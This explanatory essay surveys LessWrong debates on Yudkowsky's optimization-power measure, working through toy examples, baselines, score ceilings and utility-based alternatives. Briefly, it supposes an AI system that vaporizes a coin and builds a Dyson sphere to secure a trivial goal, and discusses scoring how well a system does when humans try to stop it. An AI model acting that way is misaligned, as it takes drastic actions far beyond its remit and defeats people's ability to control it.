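# Should an optimizer's power be measured independently of its preferences?

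## What optimization power is, and the objection from few preferences

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a system steers the world towards the results it favours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in 2008 in essays now on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. He wanted one measure that would apply to people, chess programs and natural selection, so he based it on results rather than the mechanisms behind them. *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms, a vanishingly small fraction make a vehicle of any kind, and fewer still make one as good as the Corolla. The process that produced the car therefore hit a very small target, and the measure quantifies how small. Calculating this requires knowing what the system is aiming at, and critics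 have disputed whether a measure of power should depend on that.

### The terms, from a game of chess

An optimizer is a system that reliably moves the world towards outcomes ranked higher by some ordering. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A spectator who cannot guess its next move can still predict that it will win. Yudkowsky thought talk of goals is useful when a system's path is unpredictable but its end is predictable. By contrast, predicting where billiard balls will stop after a shot normally means working through every collision. The definition doesn't require a mind, or even a boundary between an agent and its surroundings. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) applies the same idea to a container of gas, with its states ordered by entropy. In this literature, "wants" and "prefers" therefore describe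 the outcomes a system tends to produce and imply nothing about experience.

An outcome is one of the ways the world can turn out, and the person measuring decides how to divide them up. For chess, she might list three outcomes (win, draw, loss) or every possible final position. The baseline is the probability distribution she assumes those outcomes would have without the optimizer's influence. For Deep Blue, she could replace its choices with random legal moves and ask how often that side would still beat Kasparov, which is almost never.

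A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. For example, a player might rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Real orderings can also leave some outcomes uncompared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows she prefers the first and so doesn't need to decide how the other four compare.

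A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which determine how the system ranks those outcomes and which gambles it prefers. Tournament chess gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player who cares only about expected points is indifferent between a certain draw and a coin flip between winning and losing. Another player, who needs a win to take the title, ranks the outcomes the same way but might value a draw at 0.1, and would then prefer the coin flip. Only the ratios of differences between the numbers matter, so 10, 5 and 0 describe the first player's preferences just as well as 1, ½ and 0.

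The score is in bits, one for each halving of probability. Getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it is a ten-bit event.

### Yudkowsky's measure and what it was for

The fuller statement is *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome x that the system reached. Add up the baseline probability of x and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high in the system's own preference ordering. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

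OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the baseline. If the unsteered world would produce a result at least as good one time in a million, the result scores 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20. The logarithm also means that scores for independent tasks can be added. A system that hits a target covering 1/4 of the possibilities in one task (2 bits) and 1/8 in another (3 bits) has hit a target covering 1/32 of the joint possibilities (5 bits).

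Yudkowsky wanted to measure how surprising a result would be if nothing were steering toward it. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, summarized the essay as saying that a process is more powerful the less likely its goals would be to come about without it. A very improbable success is then evidence that an optimizer was at work.

Yudkowsky himself raised the obvious objection that any result looks optimized if the observer chooses the preferences after seeing it. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence with odds of about one in a billion, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would be credited with 30 bits of optimization power. His remedy was to assume there is a mind only if stating its preferences and power shortens the rest of the description of events by more than the statement adds. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because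 "it always lands heads" is already as short as the description gets.

One commenter under the essay made a subtler objection: if an observer knows that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer being present, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter was right, because the score gives only the probability of doing at least that well without an optimizer, and evidence also depends on how likely the actual result would be with one. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) was even more sceptical, arguing that such a definition cannot help anyone track the pace of AI development because it merely applies the general rules of inference to a vague idea of an "optimization process".

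### Eight outcomes

In 2012 LessWrong had no settled version of the measure. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asked whether a fully defined and agreed version existed, and one commenter replied that Yudkowsky's attempt was of little practical use. That June, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through the definition with a toy example in a post on the forum.

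There are eight possible outcomes, X0 to X7, all equally likely without the system. The system gives them utilities of 0 to 7, in that order. Armstrong scored X4, X6 and X7; the other rows use the same formula.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Baseline probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
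| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X2 | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

The scores in the last column average about 1.09 bits, which is the expected score when nothing steers the outcome. A system that reaches X4 once scores 1 bit, so that result is no sign of steering.

Armstrong noticed that "equally likely without the system" relies on an unstated step. Each outcome is a way the whole world could turn out, and a world with the system in it differs from one without it. To use the baseline, the measurer has to treat X6-with-the-system and X6-without-it as a single outcome, which means deciding which differences to ignore. The score also depends on how many outcomes are possible. Armstrong, crediting a commenter called Tim Tyler, described an agent that must print a non-negative integer and prefers smaller ones. It prints 0. If the printer handles up to ten digits and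 every number is equally likely at baseline, the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66, even though the problem is no harder.

### The objection

The objection came up in the comments on Armstrong's post, in reply to a puzzle about gambles. Suppose the system gets X7 half the time and X4 the other half. Averaging their scores, 3 and 1, gives 2 bits, the same as getting X6 for certain. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the ranking and the scores stay the same, but the gamble becomes enormously better than X6. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 still scores 2 but is now enormously better than the gamble. No rule for averaging the scores can reflect these changes, because the scores are the same in every case.

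A commenter answered that Armstrong was mixing preferences with utilities, and suggested two kinds of optimization power. A preference-centric measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, while a utility-centric measure also uses how much better one outcome is than another. The commenter thought that both could be useful, depending on the subject, and that one can translate between rankings and utilities even where one is the more natural choice. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008. He said that to judge a mind's plans when their results are uncertain, an observer needs the mind's utility function, and can then ask how many possible plans have equal or greater expected utility.

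The same commenter goes further, objecting that the original definition requires the agent to have "a rich set of preferences". The commenter would still call an agent powerful if it preferred little but would have been very effective had it preferred more. The commenter concludes that the most useful concept will be "independent of the optimizer's actual preferences (or utility)", so moving from a preference-centric to a utility-centric measure would not be enough.

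The comment has no worked example, but one under *Measuring Optimization Power* fits it well. In it, an AI system's only goal is that a particular coin not come up heads on its next flip. The system vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's energy, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. Left alone, the coin would have failed to come up heads slightly more than half the time. Because every outcome without heads ties for best, the system scores slightly less than one bit even after building the sphere, and that is the most it can score with this goal.

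### Three meanings of "power"

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "power" to mean what a system has achieved, what it could achieve, or how good it is at finding ways to achieve its goals.

Armstrong read the formula as measuring achievement, since it starts from the state the system actually reached. By this measure, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Armstrong did not consider this a drawback, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances, not how it would do in others. A reader, Cyan, objected that achievement can come from luck, since winning the lottery does not make buying the ticket sensible. Armstrong replied that this part of his post dealt only with outcomes the system could choose with certainty, and that a lottery ticket would be treated later, as a gamble.

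A system's reach is the set of outcomes it is able to bring about. The king has a long reach even before he gives an order. Reach depends heavily on circumstances. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a vastly intelligent AI system on a computer that has sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside. The system can only work out what it would do. Its reach and its achievement are both close to nil, but it would be odd to conclude that it is stupid.

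An agent can also have great reach with little skill at finding the means. Another commenter imagined the village idiot learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about a good deal that Einstein cannot, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from raw optimization power too. In *Optimization* he proposed measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources the system uses. He could therefore call evolution stupid by human standards while admitting that no engineer can yet build a butterfly. A reader of that essay objected that if resources aren't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

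It is less clear how the score should account for the resources an optimizer uses. In a comment on MinibearRex's repost, Richard Kennaway asked whether the score should be a rate, in bits per second, but immediately objected that a rate grows with clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster does not make it intelligent.

The three can differ widely, as they do in the coin-guarding system. It achieves less than one bit, but its reach extends to engineering around a star, which it could hardly do without great skill. The 2012 commenter described the neglected kind of power as being "very effective with its capacities". A system might be effective because it has a great deal to work with or because it makes good use of very little, and the comment leaves open which of these a measure independent of preferences should capture.

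## Scoring a system by its ranking of outcomes

To score a system by its ranking alone, a measurer divides up the possible outcomes, fixes a baseline, ranks the outcomes as the system does, identifies the one it reached and applies Yudkowsky's formula. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, gives a small example. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room and counts two outcomes, tidy and untidy. Her baseline is what she believes would happen without the robot. She gives "tidy" a probability of 1 in 2,048, because a room rarely becomes tidy on its own. The robot ranks tidy above untidy. If she uses the robot and the room ends up tidy, the robot scores −log₂(1/2,048), or 11 bits.

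### What the measurer has to decide

In Yudkowsky's original description, the measurer could count outcomes, but the score then depends on how finely she divides them. In Armstrong's example of eight equally likely outcomes, reaching X7 scores 3 bits. If she notices that X7 covers ten slightly different states and lists them separately, 10 of the 17 outcomes are now as good as the result, and the score by counting falls to 0.77 bits, although nothing in the world has changed. If she uses probabilities instead, the ten states share X7's original probability of 1/8, and the score stays at 3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses probabilities even where counting would be possible, so that 2 bits always means a 1-in-4 chance of doing as well by default.

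The baseline turns a ranking into a number. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up or down, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually takes more, such as a probability measure.

Any two states must be either ranked or tied. Alex Altair explains in *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) that the measurer has to know, for any two states, whether to credit the system for getting above one of them. In his example of three coin flips, more heads are better and sequences with the same number of heads tie, so the eight possible sequences fall into four classes. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because half of the sequences have at least two heads. One head scores 0.19 bits, and no heads scores 0.

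The measurer must also decide when to measure the outcome, because most processes have no clear end. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers measuring at a fixed time or once the state has roughly settled, but finds no natural way to choose the time or the test for settling. The measurer can't average the ranks along the way either, since ranks aren't quantities. Altair answers in a comment quoted there that only the later state counts. If an agent cares about having done something earlier, its memory of doing so is part of the later state.

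A single result may also be lucky or unlucky. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a puzzle-solving machine with eight possible end states. In three runs, it reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once, scoring 2, 2 and 3. Adding the scores gives 7, but then any machine could raise its total by running more often. Averaging them gives 2.33, which could still be well off if the three runs were atypical. The commenter proposed taking the expected score over all the results the machine tends to produce. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the score of an action in the same way, so it has the problem with gambles that Armstrong found.

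### The ceiling

However good the result, the outcomes at least as good as it always include the whole top class, the outcomes tied for best. Their combined baseline probability therefore can't be lower than that of the top class, and the score can't be higher than

−log₂ P(top class)

A system gets this score when it reaches any outcome in the top class. For the eight equally likely outcomes, the ceiling depends on the ranking as follows.

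| Ranking | Levels | Probability of top class | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 best, then X6, X5 and so on down to X0 | 8 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| X7 best, all others tied | 2 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| X4 to X7 tied for best, then X3, X2, X1, X0 | 5 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| X4 to X7 tied for best, X0 to X3 tied for worst | 2 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| All eight tied | 1 | 8/8 | 0 bits |

Contrary to the 2012 objection, the measure doesn't strictly need an agent with a rich set of preferences. An agent that wants only X7 and is indifferent among the rest can score 3 bits, as much as an agent that ranks all eight outcomes. An agent with five levels in its ranking can score at most 1 bit if it is equally satisfied with anything from X4 up. An agent's maximum score is low when the baseline is already likely to produce an outcome that fully satisfies it.

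The tidying robot also has only one preference, and it scores 11 bits. Altair's draft describes a rocket that carries samples back from a distant planet. Nearly every state with the samples safely on Earth is good and every other state is equally bad, so there are barely more than two levels of preference, but very few of the places the samples could end up are on Earth.

Ranking levels below the top outcome affect the score for partial success. An agent that ranks all eight outcomes scores 2 bits for reaching X6, while one that wants only X7 scores 0 bits for reaching X6.

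A narrower version of the objection still holds. Suppose two agents are both content with any outcome from X4 to X7. One can bring about any of the eight outcomes, while the other can only turn X3 into X4. Both start at X3, move to X4, and score 1 bit, which is the most either could score. The 2012 commenter would want to call the first agent powerful, but its extra abilities would affect its score only if it had a different goal.

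The ceiling is also sensitive to small changes in preference. If the versatile agent preferred X7 even slightly to X4, X5 and X6, its ceiling would jump from 1 bit to 3. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), which checks several proposals against a list of desirable properties, proves that Yudkowsky's measure isn't continuous. A tiny change in how much a system values an outcome can create or break a tie, which makes the score jump. This is a problem when measuring real systems, because it is hard to tell a true tie from a very slight preference by observing behaviour.

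### Goals that are too hard

Armstrong described the opposite problem. Take a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet, and exactly the same system with the goal of composing a brilliant sonnet while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. He said that the sonnet writer has more optimization power, even though the Andromeda system is plausibly more dangerous. (He didn't say why, but presumably it would need a great many more resources to get there.)

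This confused one commenter, who thought a sonnet in Andromeda should take more optimization power than a sonnet anywhere because it is a smaller target.

They were both right, because a harder goal raises the score a system would get for succeeding but can lower the score it actually gets. Suppose the baseline probability of a brilliant sonnet is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the probability of a brilliant sonnet composed in Andromeda is 2⁻¹⁴⁰. The sonnet writer succeeds and scores 100 bits. The Andromeda system would score 140 if it succeeded, which is what the commenter had in mind. But it has no more ability than the sonnet writer, and if it never leaves Earth and ranks all failures as equally bad, it scores 0.

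Reporting the maximum possible score next to the actual score would help. An agent that scores 1 bit out of a possible 1 has got everything it wanted and may be capable of more. One that scores 0 out of 140 has either failed or not tried. The measurer still can't determine how much ability either agent has, but she can see that a low score isn't a sign of weakness when it is the highest score possible.

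Armstrong himself suggested measuring "opposed" optimization power, or how well the system does when humans want to stop it. He noted that a very capable system with a nearly unachievable goal would still score low, and wondered whether the gap between its ordinary and opposed scores might be a better measure. But the gap doesn't distinguish an unstoppable system from a helpless one unless the measurer also reports one of the two scores. With the same eight outcomes and baseline, a system that reaches X7 when left alone but only X5 when people resist scores 3 bits and then 1.42, a gap of 1.58. A system that no one can hold back reaches X7 both times, so its gap is 0. The Andromeda system's gap is also 0, because it makes no progress either way.

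A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* proposed putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end, or which one's goal the room satisfies. This would be a fair test of systems with incompatible goals. But an easily satisfied system might lose because it had no reason to fight, or "win" because the room was likely to satisfy its goal whichever system prevailed.

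### What a system does and what it could do

Armstrong accepted that the idiot king outscores the brilliant peasant, because he wanted to measure actual power. That is a sensible aim for someone worried about what a system might do next week. By the same reasoning, a naive search program running across the whole internet outscores a much better program on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the 1940s.

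One commenter replied that a score based on achievement mixes up the optimizer with its surroundings. The commenter agreed that the dangerous optimizers are the ones with actual power, but found it clearer to treat optimization power as a potential that becomes dangerous in a suitable environment. Cyan, the reader who had brought up lottery tickets, proposed calculating something like this by choosing a set of starting situations and scoring the system by its worst or average result across them.

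In a hypothetical case, again with eight outcomes, the king reaches X7 (3 bits) from the throne but only X1 (0.19 bits) from a hut. The peasant reaches X5 (1.42 bits) from the hut and would reach X7 (3 bits) from the throne. The king scores higher when each is measured where they actually live (3 to 1.42), but the peasant scores higher on their worst results (1.42 to 0.19) and on their averages (2.2 to 1.6).

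Averaging over starting points solves the problem of the idiot king, although someone has to choose the starting points and decide how much each one counts. It doesn't solve the problem of the contented agent. With the baseline held fixed, an agent satisfied by any outcome from X4 to X7 scores at most 1 bit from every starting point, so its average can't exceed 1 bit.

### The size of the search and the cost of searching

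Tim Tyler complained for several years that the score mostly reflects the size of the space the measurer has specified. Armstrong adapted the printer example, with its scores of 33 and 66 bits, from one of Tyler's. In Tyler's version, the task is to find the smallest prime number above a million, with an upper limit of either a billion or a trillion. The answer is 1,000,003 in both cases, and nobody would look for it near the upper limit. But if every whole number in the range is equally likely, raising the limit from a billion to a trillion raises the score from about 30 bits to about 40.

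Some search spaces have no natural limit. Tyler's example was finding the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. Raising the maximum program length from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to the work, but it increases the score for finding the shortest program from about 8 billion bits to about 80 billion. Another commenter pointed out that the score can also be too low. If larger numbers are better and there is no largest number, any answer scores zero, because practically all the alternatives beat it.

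Cyan thought the size of the space would stop mattering if people only compared processes with each other. This works for the printer. Suppose a second, clumsier agent prints 999. On the ten-digit printer it scores 23.3 bits, ten fewer than the agent that prints 0. On the twenty-digit printer it scores 56.5 bits, still ten fewer. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out the size of the space, as long as both agents face the same space and the same evenly spread baseline. In a draft, Altair uses the same subtraction to compare two states of one system and calls the result relative optimization.

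Subtracting one score from another doesn't tell us which task was harder. A commenter called Toby compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all ones and all zeros, and finding either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. If a million times as many strings are nice songs, writing one scores about 20 bits less, although it is obviously harder. Yudkowsky answered that the repetitive string looks easy because a person immediately sees the short program for it. A mind that could only try strings at random and ask whether they passed would find the repetitive string harder to produce than the song. He preferred to keep optimization power as the simple quantity and use it as the basis for a separate notion of how impressive a solution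 is.

Tyler also complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and the time taken, which designers of search algorithms normally measure. He asked why anyone would call the result a "power" rather than a "factor". He added that counting the better solutions a search has missed often takes an enormous amount of computation, whereas its running time is easy to record.

In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic again objected that exhaustive search would win. The reply was that the outcome already reflects the resources a system uses. If someone will smash an AI system in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it produces nothing and scores zero. The critic answered that exhaustive search then gets one score with ten minutes to run and another with ten years. The reply accepted this, but said that the score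 belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and fails only for someone who wants to score an algorithm in the abstract. This position is consistent, and scoring the whole system is also why the program on Colossus loses.

Altair later proposed, in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), reserving the word "power" for bits per unit of time, as in physics, where power is energy per unit of time. Using a rate would remove the cap on the contented agent's score, since 1 bit in a millisecond is 1,000 bits per second. But the score would reflect how quickly the agent got the little it wanted, and Kennaway's point about the fast desk calculator applies.

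### Choosing the baseline

The printer's 33 and 66 bits come from assuming that every number is equally likely. If an unsteered printer instead picks a length at random and then a number of that length, it prints 0 one time in 100 with up to ten digits and one time in 200 with up to twenty. The agent that prints 0 then scores 6.6 bits with up to ten digits and 7.6 with up to twenty, so doubling the number of digits adds 1 bit instead of 33. If an idle printer would print 0 anyway, the agent scores 0 bits.

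The baseline is also supposed to leave out the optimizer. In 2012 Altair asked whether this means that the matter making up the optimizer is gone, that the matter is there but does nothing, or that the optimizer never existed. Altair also asked what counts as doing nothing. For Deep Blue, the score depends on the answers. If its side makes no moves, it always loses on time, so a win has a baseline probability of zero and an infinite score. If its side makes random legal moves, the score is large but finite.

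A commenter suggested using random outputs as the baseline for any system. For an AI system that acts on the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, the baseline would be the outcomes that would follow if every signal it could send were equally likely. For a person, the signals would be those that leave the brain through the nerves. The commenter was proposing a score based on utilities, but the baseline also works with a ranking. It was attractive because it separates optimization power from physical power. For example, a paralysed person's brain can't send a signal that raises her arm, but that doesn't make her less intelligent.

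Suppose the idiot king and the peasant both want a feast and both get one. If random royal commands would produce a feast one time in 8, the king scores 3 bits. If random behaviour by the peasant would produce one only one time in 1,000, the peasant scores about 10 bits. Paralysis is harder to correct for. Someone who can only blink, and who would switch on a lamp about half the time by blinking at random, earns 1 bit for switching it on deliberately, however clever she is. Another commenter noticed that the method also depends on where the damage is, because an injury to the brain changes the signals and an injury to the nerves doesn't. The proposer was happy with that, and said that a man in a prison cell isn't less intelligent for having less freedom.

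Altair had considered random outputs but objected that many optimizers have no clear boundary or list of outputs. He counted natural selection, car factories and forest fires among these optimizers. He included forest fires because they reliably turn forests into burnt forests. The commenter thought that if a forest fire doesn't fit the model, it may not be useful to call it an optimizer. Altair also asked why all outputs should be treated as equally likely, since we usually know more about a system than how many outputs it has. The commenter replied that choosing means treating all the options equally and then comparing them.

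His strongest objection was that random outputs can be very destructive, so they make a strange default. A car with random controls drives into things, while a car with no ability stays parked. If random control ends in a crash nine times out of ten, a parked car scores at least 3.3 bits for doing nothing, whereas it would score 0 against an idle baseline. The commenter accepted that this is how a stupid process behaves when it controls powerful machinery. Even if so, part of the score for a system with powerful machinery comes from not wrecking things.

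The baseline can also be another agent. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests fixing a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and measuring how much better or worse other agents do. Yudkowsky thought that people do something like this without noticing, by taking the solutions obvious to a human as the baseline and counting only what goes beyond them. He gave this as one reason many people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress.

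The baseline can also depend on what the measurer knows. Altair imagines space probes landing on a planet hidden by cloud and rolling to the bottom of its craters. Someone who can't see the surface would be surprised that they gather there, but someone with a map would expect it, and if she uses her expectations as the baseline, the score falls to almost zero. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that, in the same way, any optimizer would stop being one once it was understood. The person with the tidying robot answered that her baseline describes the room without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change it. Anyone who would rather not rely on imagined worlds can mess up the room the same way twice and record what happens with the robot and then without it.

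Even with a clear baseline, the score depends heavily on where the system is. Another commenter in that discussion pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If a taco turns up by default half the time in Berkeley and one time in 1,024 in the desert, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 bits in the desert. The commenter found it odd for optimization power to be largely a fact about the environment, and thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem, basically". They were also reluctant to credit great power to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home. The formula can give that person a high or a low score, because watching television at home is extremely rare among all possible arrangements of matter but common among the ways the evening was likely to go.

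The taco example also suggests a way to test an easily satisfied agent. Someone who wants only a taco can score at most 1 bit in Berkeley but 10 in the desert, with the same preferences in both. A measurer who suspects that a satisfied system is capable of more can therefore move it to a place where the outcome it wants is unlikely by default. The coin-guarding AI system can score almost 1 bit in an ordinary room. If a rival machine would otherwise force heads 1,023 times out of 1,024, and the measurer counts the rival as part of the baseline, the system can score 10 bits with the same goal. This works only for systems that prefer some outcomes to others. An agent that is indifferent to everything scores 0 even in the desert, because some outcome is certain to happen under any baseline.

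## Scoring a system by the utility it gains

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Altair described this problem in a 2012 post on LessWrong. Suppose two optimizers reach outcomes of equal utility, and each beats the same share of the alternatives. Yudkowsky's formula gives them equal scores. But if the few outcomes that one of them missed were enormously better, that optimizer seems less impressive than the other. If the outcomes it beat had included some terrible ones, it would seem more impressive, because it avoided them.

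In the example of eight equally likely outcomes, any system that ranks them from X0 (worst) to X7 (best) and reaches X6 scores 2 bits. But its gain in expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) depends heavily on how much utility it assigns to each outcome.

| Utilities of X0 to X7 | Baseline average | Utility of X6 | Gain from reaching X6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
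| The same, but X7 is worth 700 | 90.1 | 6 | −84.1 |
| The same, but X0 is worth −700 | −84 | 6 | 90 |

The system in the middle row would have done better, on average, by leaving things to chance.

Agents choosing under uncertainty also need to know how much better one state is than another. In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair imagined five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent in state C. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. Another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't settle which action is better. By then, however, Altair had decided that the sizes of the differences between states matter only for agents, and that optimization itself is just movement up an ordering. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their error, never has to compare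 such gambles.

The gains in the table can't serve as scores, because utilities have no natural unit, and multiplying them all by ten makes every gain ten times larger. A utility-centric measure therefore needs some way to set a unit.

### Growth rates and the missing zero

Altair's own attempt in 2012 was based on how expected utility changes over time. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to mean exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and get increasing returns.

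The plain rate of change fails the second test, since a constant rate gives growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by the current expected utility gives exponential growth, as a fixed interest rate does, but the sign comes out wrong below zero. A system whose expected utility stands at −10 and is falling by 1 a day would score −1/−10, or +0.1. Altair therefore divided by the size of the expected utility without its sign:

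power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

He found the absolute value ad hoc, and disliked that the score grows without bound as expected utility approaches zero. A bigger problem is that utilities have no natural zero either. In the eight-outcome example, moving from the baseline to X7 raises expected utility from 3.5 to 7, a gain of 100%. Adding 10 to every utility changes no preference, but it reduces the gain to 26%. Subtracting 3.5 instead makes the baseline zero, so the percentage gain is undefined.

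Altair suggested that utility might have a real zero. Nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. A system with no resources can't do anything, so having none could count as zero. One commenter replied that "the utility of stubbing your toe" means the difference it makes, which doesn't set a zero for the whole scale. The commenter also thought Altair was confusing the utility of the present state with the resources for improving future states. That seems right, because a system can have no resources in a world that already suits it. *What is optimization power, formally?* later called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

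### Dividing by the spread

The commenter who proposed random outputs as a baseline also proposed scoring an agent by the expected utility of what it does minus the average expected utility of everything it could have done. Alex Mennen, another commenter, first suggested dividing this gain by the average, then saw that this makes no sense when the average is zero or negative. He instead proposed dividing by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Adding a constant to every utility changes neither the gain nor the standard deviation, and multiplying every utility by ten multiplies both by ten, so the score stays the same.

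A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a similar measure, which divides the gain in utility by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. For utilities of 0 to 7, the standard deviation is 2.29, so X6 scores 2.5/2.29, or 1.09, and X7 scores 1.53. This measure can handle Armstrong's gamble, on which every way of averaging the ranking scores failed.

| Utilities of X0 to X7 | X6 for certain | X7 or X4 at even odds |
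|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| The same, but X7 is worth ten trillion | −0.38 | 1.13 |
| X7 is worth ten trillion and X6 one less | 1.73 | 0.58 |

In each row the prospect with the higher expected utility gets the higher score.

It also answers Tyler's complaint about the printer. If every number is equally likely and the agent values printing N at −N, printing 0 scores 1.73 whether the printer has ten digits or twenty. The drawback is that printing 999 on the ten-digit printer also scores 1.73. The scores of the clever agent that prints 0 and the clumsy one that prints 999 differ only in the seventh decimal place, because both numbers are so much smaller than a typical ten-digit number.

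Altair thought that avoiding terrible outcomes should make an optimizer more impressive, but in Altair's disaster case it lowers the score. When X0 is worth −700, the score for reaching X6 falls from 1.09 to 0.39, even though the gain is 90. The possible disaster widens the spread so much that even X7 scores only 0.39.

In Mennen's version, an agent with exactly two options always scores 1 for choosing the better one. The average utility is halfway between the two and the standard deviation is half their difference, so the size of the difference cancels out.

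The 2023 commenter recommended the standard deviation for weak optimizers, where the whole distribution matters. For strong ones, which come close to the best possible outcome, they suggested dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. X7 then scores 1 and X6 scores 0.71. This second method requires a best outcome, or at least an upper limit on utility. Neither score is in bits, and the commenter advised giving up bits altogether for utility-based measures.

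### A share of the available utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to keep the bits. In place of the share of baseline probability in Yudkowsky's formula, it used the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It counted each utility upwards from the worst outcome, so that the zero is no longer arbitrary:

score(x) = −log₂ (utility from outcomes at least as good as x / utility from all outcomes)

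The measure weights each outcome's utility by its baseline probability. The eight outcomes have utilities of 0 to 7, which add up to 28, leaving out the common factor of 1/8. X7 contributes 7 of the 28, so reaching it scores 2 bits. X6 and X7 together contribute 13, so reaching X6 scores 1.11 bits.

The post's motivating case had three outcomes. Reaching the middle one ought to count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But the formula always gives the middle outcome 0 bits, because the worst outcome's utility is set to zero and the other two supply the whole total. Stranger still, if X7 is worth ten trillion, it supplies nearly all the utility, and a system that reaches it scores almost nothing.

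The post rejected the measure for a different reason, its dependence on the worst outcome. Suppose the measurer adds an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that has no chance of happening, with or without the system. The post claims that this can make the score arbitrarily low. For the eight outcomes, the formula gives the opposite result. The score for X7 rises from 2 bits to almost 3, and the score for X6 rises from 1.11 to almost 2. When utility is counted from −1,000, the difference between 0 and 7 hardly matters, so each outcome's share of the utility is close to its share of the probability, and the score is nearly Yudkowsky's original score. The imaginary outcome still ruins the measure, because it removes the information about the sizes of utility differences that the measure was supposed to add.

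One reader suggested counting from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If the status quo means the baseline average, gains and losses cancel, so the formula divides by zero. Another reader proposed asking how rarely the baseline gives a utility as high as the system's expected utility, then withdrew the idea on being told that it was Yudkowsky's measure again. The two measures are the same when the outcome is certain. For a gamble, the sizes of the utilities only determine where the gamble ranks among the outcomes. In Armstrong's original case, X6 for certain has an expected utility of 6 and the gamble has 5.5, yet both score 2 bits, because in each case only X6 and X7 are worth at least that much. Yudkowsky's suggestion for plans, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, also uses utilities only to rank the plans.

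### Six requirements and a theorem

The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published three months later, began with the properties a measure should have. The score depends on the baseline p, the distribution q over outcomes that the system brings about, and the utility function u. It should meet six conditions:

- A small change in p, q or u changes the score only slightly (continuity).
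- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score alone.
- The score is zero when expected utility is the same as at baseline.
- A result with higher expected utility gets a higher score (strict monotonicity).
- A coin flip between two results scores the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds (linearity).

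A seventh condition, left informal, was that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't merely restate expected utility.

Yudkowsky's measure fails the zero condition as well as continuity, since a system that changes nothing in the eight-outcome example still averages 1.09 bits. It also fails strict monotonicity. If three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, a system that always gets 3 scores 0.58 bits. A system that gets 0 or 4 on a coin flip averages 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

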